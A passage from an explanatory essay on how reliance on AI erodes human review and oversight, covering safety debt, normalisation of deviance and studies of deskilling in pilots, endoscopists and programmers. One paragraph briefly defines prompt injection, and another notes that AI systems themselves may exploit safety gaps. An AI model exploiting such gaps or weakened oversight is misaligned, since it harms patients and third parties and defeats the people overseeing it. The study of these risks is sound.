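Suppose an office handles 10,000 documents a year, one in ten has an error, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. They make 900 corrections and leave 100 errors. The next year AI doubles the number of documents, and the error rate stays the same. The same staff have half as long to review each document, and their catch rate falls to 45 per cent. They again make 900 corrections, so a manager who tracked only corrections would see no change, but they now leave 1,100 errors.

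There is some evidence that reviewers with less time miss more errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the average patent was less likely to be valid. Naito also cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two computing conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Other researchers can now cite those papers.

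Naito's model is a hypothesis without measured values, and it applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as courts, patent offices and journals. A hospital has some control over its caseload, so its managers may be able to match reviewers' time to it if they choose to.

### How habits loosen

People can become less strict even where no errors remain in the records. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles came back safely, and with each return the damage seemed more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure becomes the new standard.

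The engineers may have felt they had more evidence than they did. Challenger's last flight came after 24 successful shuttle flights. By the rule Lijo applies to audits, that record can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 12 per cent.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why such changes tend to go in one direction. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both push work towards the limit of what is safe, and people may not know where that limit lies until they cross it. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, later wrote of "drift into failure", in which each step is small and makes sense to the person taking it, as happened with the radiologists in the invented hospital.

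A habit can also become unsafe when circumstances change. Judges who let a lawyer draft their orders were trusting the lawyer to have looked up the cases. Once lawyers could produce convincing citations with AI without looking anything up, signing a draft carried a new risk.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual, systemic over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He considers these models unreliable and untrusted parts of any system. Willison (2025), a programmer who comments on AI, links the essay to a worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. He asks whether anyone will care about the danger before a high-profile attack causes real economic harm.

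A period without failures is consistent with Rehberger's warning, but also with a risk that really is small. We can't tell which from theories of drift, because investigators usually trace drift backwards from an accident and seldom study organisations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm. Relaxing a rule can be right if someone has measured the error rate, as Lijo did, but people who relax one only because nothing has gone wrong yet may be repeating the shuttle engineers' mistake.

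### From technical debt to safety debt

This use of "debt" comes from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing imperfect code to borrowing money. The team releases its product sooner, then pays interest in the form of slower work until it rewrites the code. In 2015 David Sculley and colleagues at Google extended the idea to machine learning, where much of the debt lies outside the code. For example, other teams may start using a model's output without telling the people who maintain the model. Changing the model, even to improve it, can then break those teams' systems.

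*A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment* (2026) describes when such debt grows. A team divides its effort between new work and repair. Let each unit of new work add α units of debt, and each unit of repair remove β units, where β is below one because repairs are imperfect. The debt then stays level if the share of effort that goes to repair is

α / (α + β)

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.8, the team must spend about 11 per cent of its effort on repair to keep the debt from growing. If careless checking doubles α to 0.2, it must spend 20 per cent. The model also includes interest, because a team with more debt works more slowly and so repairs less in the same share of its time.

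A team can plan repairs like this only if it knows what is broken, so it can't schedule time to fix a false allergy that nobody has noticed. With quality debt, the team must first search for the errors, and searching may take more work than fixing them.

In 2018, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser applied the idea to safety in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*. They were building software to fly rescue drones, and used "safety debt" for safety obligations that a team leaves unmet so that it can release a working version. They wanted the software to control up to 50 drones at once, but it could not yet reliably keep them from colliding. So they recorded the missing protection and let field tests continue only if no two flight routes overlapped.

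The team's own safety requirements included letting a person take control of a drone on request, and this feature had worked on numerous flights. Then a new operator took over with the throttle lever pushed fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team blamed insufficient training, and relied on training as a temporary safeguard until they could make the drone hover by itself at the handover. The earlier flights were good evidence about the software and the people who flew them, but weak evidence about the next operator.

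In the position paper *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. They argue that this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because AI systems' abilities and uses change unpredictably, and some gaps can't be closed without solving open scientific problems. The harm also falls largely on third parties, and attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

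Safety debt here means the accumulated gap between the protection a safety claim assumes and the protection that exists. The principal is the cost of closing the gap today. The interest is what the organisation pays while the gap stays open, including any rise in the cost of closing it. The exposure is the harm that could happen in the meantime. An organisation can have safety debt without quality debt, for instance if its records are accurate but its staff could no longer spot a serious error.

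### A debt card for the claim that the operator will catch the error

Wallich and Douglas propose that organisations keep a register of "debt cards", which link a safety claim to the evidence for it and the decisions the organisation has made. They also want organisations to assess how that evidence degrades over time. Here is how the invented hospital might have filled in a card shortly before it replaced its scanner, using made-up figures.

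| Entry | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The doctor on duty will notice a large bleed that the software misses, and will overrule it in time for surgery. |
| Evidence | In a trial three years ago, doctors caught 90 per cent of the software's errors. Nobody has reported a serious miss since. |
| Changes since then | Most doctors look at the software's answer first. Two have never worked a night without it. A new scanner arrives next month. |
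| Time available | Surgery must begin within 120 minutes of the scan. |
| Time needed | 70 minutes with a practised doctor, 135 with a new one. |
| Principal | Recheck a sample of scans marked clear, and retrain the doctors. |
| Interest | Each year there are more doctors to retrain and more old scans to recheck. |
| Exposure | Every patient with a large bleed that the software misses. |
| Decision | Keep the software, but have a second doctor read night scans unaided until the catch rate is known. The head of radiology reviews this in three months. |

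The two rows on time apply a simple test. A person can prevent the harm only if

time until harm > time to detect the error + time to respond

A practised doctor might see the bleed in ten minutes and take an hour to alert the surgeons and get the patient into theatre. That total of 70 minutes leaves time to spare. A new doctor might take 30 minutes to decide that something is wrong and another 45 to reach a consultant and persuade her. The same hour of preparation then brings the total to 135 minutes, which is too late to save the patient. The software and its error are the same in both cases. The average of the two times, about 103 minutes, would appear to pass, so the hospital has to apply the test to the slowest person it puts on duty.

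The test also separates the dangers of lasting errors from those of immediate ones. Lasting errors build up more, but they usually leave more time for correction. It took 13 months to get the invented cases out of the divorce order, and the court could still grant a new hearing. A false allergy may sit in a record for years, giving many people a chance to notice it before an emergency, when a doctor must rely on it within minutes. A missed bleed adds little to the buildup of errors but may leave almost no time to correct it.

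### Where the comparison with debt breaks down

The comparison with debt is imperfect because borrowers decide to borrow, while nobody in the invented hospital decided to let the catch rate fall. Cunningham's programmers knew they were taking a shortcut, and Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition refers to decisions about priorities. The hospital's managers did choose to give each doctor more scans, but they probably thought they were improving efficiency, not borrowing against safety.

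A borrower also knows how much they owe, whereas a hospital has no statement showing how many false entries its records contain or how many of its doctors could still read a scan unaided. Wallich and Douglas's register is an attempt to provide one, though staff can record only the gaps they have thought of. They can still write "catch rate unknown" on a card, which at least keeps people from treating a year with no reported errors as proof that errors are being caught.

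Borrowers normally repay their own loans, which gives them a reason to stop borrowing. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that the consequences of poorly checked AI output often fall instead on the people who receive it, such as judges, teachers, managers and colleagues. In the Georgia divorce case, the wife learned 20 months after her request that she would need another hearing. Courts sometimes make the person responsible for an error pay, but only if someone traces it to them. In a separate case that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes, a federal judge ordered a lawyer who had filed an AI-written document to pay almost $6,500 for the other side's costs in answering its bogus citations.

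Finally, many of these errors never cause harm. A patient with a false allergy on file may never need the drug. The organisation is therefore more like an uninsured driver than a borrower, because it may go decades without a loss or suffer a ruinous one suddenly. The comparison with debt is still useful for planning, because it makes people ask how much effort should go into finding and repairing old errors, but it is a poor guide to how much harm those errors will cause.

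### Whether many small risks add up to a large one

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (August 2026) had the language model GPT-4o mini generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took on or assisted with 2,078 computer-based work tasks, and label the severity of each. Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop overseeing the AI properly, accounted for 1,782 scenarios. The model's ratings seem to suggest that this danger is modest. It rated 79 per cent of these scenarios "limited", almost all the rest "high" and at most 0.1 per cent "critical".

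These labels are weak evidence about severity because they came from the model that wrote the scenarios. The 45 workers who assessed a sample found the scenarios plausible, at 4.03 out of 5, but the researchers did not ask them how severe the risks were. La Malfa and colleagues also warn that the shares describe their collection of scenarios, not how often such scenarios occur at work.

Even if each label is right, rating the scenarios one at a time hides how they combine. The model rated 88 per cent of the scenarios about agents' mistaken actions "high" or "critical", and in about 70 per cent of those the AI was assisting a person who might have stopped the mistake. Eroded oversight does little harm by itself, and its severity depends on the errors that people then fail to catch.

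Small lapses in care multiply when they weaken several checks on the same error. Suppose three people check a document independently and each misses one error in ten. All three will miss the same error one time in a thousand. If each becomes slightly less careful and misses two in ten, all three will miss it eight times in a thousand, so doubling each person's miss rate lets eight times as many errors through. If all three rely on the same AI summary, their misses are not independent, and more than one error in a thousand would have got past them even before they became less careful.

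If a thousand doctors stop questioning the same scan-reading software, one faulty update can put all of their patients at risk in the same week. Many other risks stay small. When software fails, a thousand office workers who have forgotten how to format a report without help each lose a little time, but their losses don't make one another worse.

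## Whether operators lose the skill to correct the machine

Premise 3 is that operators lose the skill to correct the system, or never develop it. The usual test is to take the AI away and see how well people manage without it. If they do badly, there are three possible reasons, one of which is unrelated to skill.

The invented hospital could have had all three problems. The consultant had once read scans unaided and had lost some of that ability from lack of practice, which is deskilling. The junior doctor had never acquired it because the software did the work she would have learned from, which is upskilling inhibition. A colleague might have kept all her skill but make less effort. After three years of glancing at scans, she might still only glance at them on a night when the software is down.

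### Telling lost skill from lost effort

All three doctors could miss the same bleed, so the hospital can't tell from a single miss which problem it has. It could find out by running a series of tests. The table gives the results each problem would produce by itself.

| Problem | Unaided, before the AI | Unaided, on an ordinary day now | Unaided now, when told it is a test | After some practice |
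|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Good | Poor | Poor | Recovers, usually faster than a beginner learns |
| Upskilling inhibition | Never good | Poor | Poor | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Drop in effort | Good | Poor | Good | Little practice needed |

Few people will fit neatly into one row. A doctor who only glances at scans isn't practising, so a drop in effort that lasts for years will probably turn into deskilling. Results can also get worse for other reasons, such as harder cases or a longer working day. To rule those out, researchers need a comparison group who did the same work over the same months without the AI. Hardly any study has both the comparison group and the full series of tests.

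Working without the AI is also a different task from noticing its errors. Most researchers measure how well people work unaided. This is a reasonable proxy for noticing errors when a person can find the error only by working out the right answer, as with a missed bleed, but a poorer one when anybody who looked would see the error.

### What airline pilots kept and what faded

Concern about fading skills in aviation predates most cockpit computers. In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well. Their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, got significantly worse.

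Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does most of the work while they are supposed to monitor it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this is enough to maintain their manual flying skills. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automation in stages. At first the autopilot flew the route. Then the pilots moved the controls themselves, with help from an automatic throttle and a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Finally they flew by the basic instruments alone, something only two of the 16 said they ever practised.

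The pilots still flew well by hand. On the way in to the airport, they missed an assigned speed by more than ten knots in seven of 48 cases, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One result even counted against the idea that their manual skills had faded. When pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only two of 32 with both off. They seem to have had trouble with partly automated flight, and Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle worked when the autopilot was off.

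The pilots did less well on tasks that required more thinking. In another part of the test, the researchers took away the computer that guides the aircraft along a pre-programmed route and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon correctly, but in five of 32 cases the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, with an average error of 4,686 feet in those five. Their altitude errors averaged 732 feet when they flew the arrival by basic instruments with the computer's route to follow.

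The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced instrument faults. In one case, the pilot's own altimeter was wrong while the others in the cockpit were right, so comparing them would have exposed the fault. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were fairly good at noticing problems but less good at troubleshooting them. This is similar to premise 3 and to the junior doctor's difficulty in the invented hospital.

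About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 6.9 per cent of the time when they flew by basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that cognitive skills may last if pilots stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. This is only a correlation among 16 pilots, and perhaps those whose thoughts wandered were weaker navigators to begin with.

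Nobody tested these pilots on beacons twenty years earlier, so the study can't prove that they got worse, but it is a fair inference because they had all trained on beacons. It is less clear how much the loss matters. Most pilots may be able to do without beacon navigation if the equipment that replaced it is reliable enough, but a loss of skill in diagnosing a faulty altimeter is harder to dismiss.

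### An experiment on flight planning

To test whether automation causes this kind of loss, researchers have to decide who uses it. Volz (2018) studied the question in flight planning, which means working out the heading, speed, time and fuel for a journey before take-off, in *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis supervised by Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University. Volz and Dorneich first interviewed six pilots, who thought calculation and estimation were especially likely to fade without practice. The pilots were happy to leave exact calculation to a computer, but a good pilot also makes a rough estimate, and so notices when the computer's answer looks wrong because somebody typed in the wrong figure.

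Fifty-nine students with no flight-planning experience learned to plan flights, and 46 of them completed all five sessions, held two weeks apart. Everyone planned a flight by hand in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept planning by hand, another alternated between hand and computer, and a third used only the computer. Performance fell most in the computer-only group, which also found the final task the most demanding, and least in the group that planned by hand throughout.

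By the last session, the computer-only students had gone eight weeks without planning a flight by hand. Their results show that using the automation was no substitute for practice. No group stopped planning flights altogether for those eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether using automation is any worse for a skill than a break of the same length. The students had also only just learned to plan flights, and beginners probably lose a skill more easily than captains do.

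### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, or endoscopist, looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark anything that resembles a polyp on the video during the examination.

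In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

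Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before.

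A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes between autumn and winter, and there were several. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that hurried or tired doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they had ever used AI.

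The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should have lowered detection, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the unaided patients in the second period were randomly assigned to go without AI.

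The centres also differed widely, which the average does not show. The table gives each centre's unaided detection rate, and the later figures are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
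| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest. The better doctors may have had more to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could also explain the pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate one autumn will tend to return towards its normal level anyway. Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, which is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Excluding the most striking centre after seeing the results is a harsh test, but it shows how much the finding depends on that centre.

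On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734), higher than on the days without AI but lower than the 28.4 per cent that the same doctors had managed before they had any AI. If they had relaxed only when the AI was off, the rate with AI ought to have matched or beaten the old one. They may have looked less carefully every day, with the AI making up only part of the difference. The winter patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or everyone may have been too busy. Once the researchers had adjusted for the patients, chance could also account for the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent.

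### Whether the Polish doctors lost skill or changed habits

Even if the fall was real and the AI caused it, it might not be deskilling, despite the paper's title. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which would be a drop in effort rather than skill. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI help. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and thinks a change of habits is more plausible.

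In one of several letters about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can count on the AI to spot polyps practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. However, nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did anything else better.

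The study has no record of how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for adenomas. Shorter withdrawals on days without AI would have suggested hurry or less effort, whereas if endoscopists had taken just as long but found fewer adenomas, lost skill would have been the more likely explanation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that better trials were now needed to establish whether the effect is real.

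### The Japanese study and the argument about it

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the hospital divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, reason for the examination and how well the bowel had been cleaned, which left 2,356 in each group. Fifty-three endoscopists did the examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). They found adenomas in 40.5 per cent of patients examined with AI and 32.4 per cent of those examined without it, according to *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at a conference.

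The researchers looked for deskilling by keeping a running tally of the unaided results against a set standard, in blocks of 50 examinations. Over the three years, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the AI arrived got better at working without it, while those who had started lower stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that unaided detection did not decline.

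This study was much longer than the Polish one and tested the same mixture of aided and unaided work. But doctors usually improve over three years anyway, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Improvement from ordinary experience could therefore have hidden a loss of skill, and the good detectors might have improved even more without AI. The study also left out examinations by novices.

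An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the paper as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. It also stated that the fall in Poland was worst among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpreted the Japanese results less favorably. They noted that doctors found more of the dangerous growths (large adenomas and cancers) in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the AI's markings may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones, in which case a good detection rate could hide worse care.

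The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives figures of 4.6 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it for high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, and 1.8 and 0.7 per cent for invasive cancers. The corresponding counts are 79 and 72 adenomas, and 31 and 16 cancers. Dividing those counts by the 2,356 patients in each group doesn't produce those percentages. The numbers fit if the percentages are shares of all the growths found. Doctors found more growths with AI, so the same number of serious ones would make up a smaller share. Counted per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups, but the difference in cancers remains. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 25.

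Even if that difference is real, it is little evidence of lost skill, because the same doctors worked in both kinds of room. It would be a fault in how they worked while the AI was on. But the team's explanation weakens their main finding a little. They point out that the cancers were large, about two centimetres across on average, and so hard to miss with or without AI, and they therefore attribute the difference to unmeasured differences between the patients. If matching could fail to account for something big enough to double the number of cancers, the mix of patients may also have changed over the three years in a way that made the doctors' unaided work look better than it was.

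### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away, which neither of those studies did. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

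| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI. Afterwards they seemed to keep some of the gain, but the group's average rose partly because the three doctors who had found polyps least often did few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (1.03 times). They did not adjust that figure for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps more common, so the figure could hide a small loss of skill. The experienced doctors hardly changed throughout. Six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did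 better and two did the same. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither learned anything lasting from the AI nor lost skill by using it.

The result is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This figure too allows for differences between doctors but not between patients. From a starting rate of 28.3 per cent, the interval corresponds to a later rate of between about 23 and 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one (an odds ratio of 0.69) therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of three or four percentage points remains quite possible. The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

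The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool or made little use of it. If they rarely used it, they kept practising as before and had no reason to lose skill, which would make the trial a weak test of how reliance affects experienced doctors. The trial also counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones, which the Polish measure included.

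### What the three studies add up to

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations between days when they used AI, while the Norwegians did theirs after the AI was gone. Doctors might look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. By the test in the table at the start of this section, that would be a drop in effort, not a loss of skill. It could still be dangerous, because when an AI system fails, the doctors using it are still used to having its help.

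The Japanese study makes this harder to believe. Its doctors also moved between aided and unaided work, but for three years instead of three months, and the researchers found no decline. Either growing experience hid the effect in Japan, or much of the Polish fall came from the busier clinics and the different patients. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the fall was uneven across the centres and the detection rate stayed low even with the AI on. It is still far from certain, and the studies differ in their AI systems, patients and measures.

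Mori is an author of the Polish study, the Norwegian trial and the conference report of the Japanese study, so the three don't come from opposing groups. The Polish team also asked for the kind of prospective research that the Norwegians were already doing. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, is similarly cautious. It finds that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with design limitations, and that this evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

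A large and lasting loss of skill after months of using AI in colonoscopy now looks unlikely, though a temporary or smaller one is still possible. However, premise 3 is mainly about people who stop practising altogether, like the hospital's consultant, whereas the doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing unaided examinations throughout. Even with the AI on, an endoscopist steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove. People have much less to practise when AI reads the whole scan or writes the whole report.

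### Skills never learned

In one sense, beginners have more to lose from AI than experts, because they haven't yet learned the skills that experts risk forgetting. But evidence from colonoscopy is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic expectations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the comparison covered the first 1,000 that each did alone and without AI.

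The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of their patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. They also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5 per cent of patients, against 7.1 per cent for the others. These results are the opposite of what upskilling inhibition would produce. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to examine the bowel slowly and in detail. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer on average to withdraw the camera, but withdrawal times were missing for more than a third of examinations.

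The study covered six thousand patients but compared only three doctors with three others, and any group of three might happen to include a couple of unusually careful people. It at least shows that learning with AI does not always leave a doctor helpless without it.

In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also encouraged them to work quickly. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

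The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. That is the skill a programmer most needs to correct code written by AI, so this experiment bears on premise 3 more directly than most. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which is probably how they learned.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or relied on it more as the task went on, averaged below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain things, or who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent or more, about as well as the group with no AI. People chose how to use it, so the better scorers may just have been keener to learn. Still, the contrast fits the colonoscopy result. An AI system that marks a possible polyp leaves the trainee to look at it and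 decide, and gives a kind of instant feedback, whereas an assistant that writes the program can remove the work people learn from.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had an AI assistant did better while they had it. Once it was gone, they did worse than people who had worked alone from the start, and were more likely to give up. About ten minutes with the assistant was enough to produce the effect.

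Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to read a passage, so this can't be deskilling in the ordinary sense. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the people who worked alone had spent those ten minutes on similar problems. The giving up looks more like a drop in effort, as somebody who has just had instant answers may find it less worthwhile to struggle with a hard question. That could matter for oversight even if it fades within the hour, because correcting a system often means persisting with a problem when the system no longer helps.

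### What short experiments leave open

These studies lasted ten minutes, an afternoon or three months, which is short compared with a career, so their results could overstate or understate the long-term loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin's programmers took their quiz right after using the library for the first time. Someone who used the library every day for a year would run into many errors that the AI couldn't fix, and might well catch up with programmers who had learned it without AI. People could also learn with experience which questions to ask the AI and which parts of the work to do themselves.

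Equally, every study described here could miss a slow loss. If reliance on AI lowered an endoscopist's unaided detection rate by one percentage point a year, from 28 per cent, the rate would fall by a quarter of a point in three months. Researchers would need roughly 500,000 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 500,000 from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. After five years the rate would have fallen by five points, and about 1,300 colonoscopies from each period would be enough. But researchers would then have to separate the effect of the AI from the effects of five years of new equipment, different patients and ageing doctors, and it would be hard to find a comparison group of endoscopists who had never used AI.

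Pilots are the nearest thing to a long-run test, but they don't settle the matter either. The pilots in Casner's study had spent 73 per cent of their flying time in aircraft with a navigation computer and still flew well by hand, but they had all first learned to fly without one. The operators in Bainbridge's automated plants had also once run them by hand, and the experienced endoscopists in Poland and Norway had learned before AI was introduced. Of all the doctors in these studies, only the three in Orzeszko's are known to have trained with AI from the beginning, and their supervisors had presumably learned without it.

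## What happens when an unprepared operator must step in

A radiologist whose skill has faded may still do well enough if she has an hour to look things up and a colleague to ask. Premise 4 is that she won't have that chance when a serious error occurs. Whether she does depends on the takeover, the moment when a person must correct or replace an automated system. That person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out.

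| Step | What slows or stops it | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Reduced monitoring | A doctor glances at a scan marked clear and moves on. |
| Work out what | An out-of-date picture of the situation, or a faded skill | The junior doctor thinks the image looks odd but can't say why. She doesn't connect it with the new scanner. |
| Choose a response | A faded skill, or doubt about overruling software that is usually right | She phones a consultant, who is also out of practice. |
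| Carry it out | A faded skill, or too little time left | They alert the surgeons too late. |

Reduced monitoring does damage twice, because someone who hasn't been watching also has an out-of-date picture when they finally look.

The time each step takes adds to the total, so an organisation can sometimes make up for one slow step by shortening another. On the hospital's debt card, the new doctor needed 135 minutes and had 120. If the hospital let her alert the surgeons while she was still trying to reach the consultant, and that saved 25 minutes, she would be in time with no more skill than before. Premise 3 would then be true of her, but premise 4 would be false. This helps only if she notices that something is wrong, because if she misses the bleed she never starts to take over.

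Aviation records suggest that people often fail to notice problems. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a study of 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the most common way people lost track of the situation. This was usually because another task distracted them, and less often because they relied too much on automation. People also sometimes keep using a system that is failing. In an experiment that Gawron also describes, a third of the pilots used an automated aid the whole time it was failing. Some may not have noticed the failure, and others may have expected the aid to recover.

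### What people lose by only watching

People who have been watching a process instead of running it are slower and worse at stepping in, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. Participants chose routes using an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, set to one of five levels from no help to full automation. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

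The more the system had been doing, the longer people took to decide and the less they understood the situation. The rank correlation with the level of automation was −0.84 for both results, where −1 would mean that every step up in automation made things worse and 0 would mean no consistent pattern.

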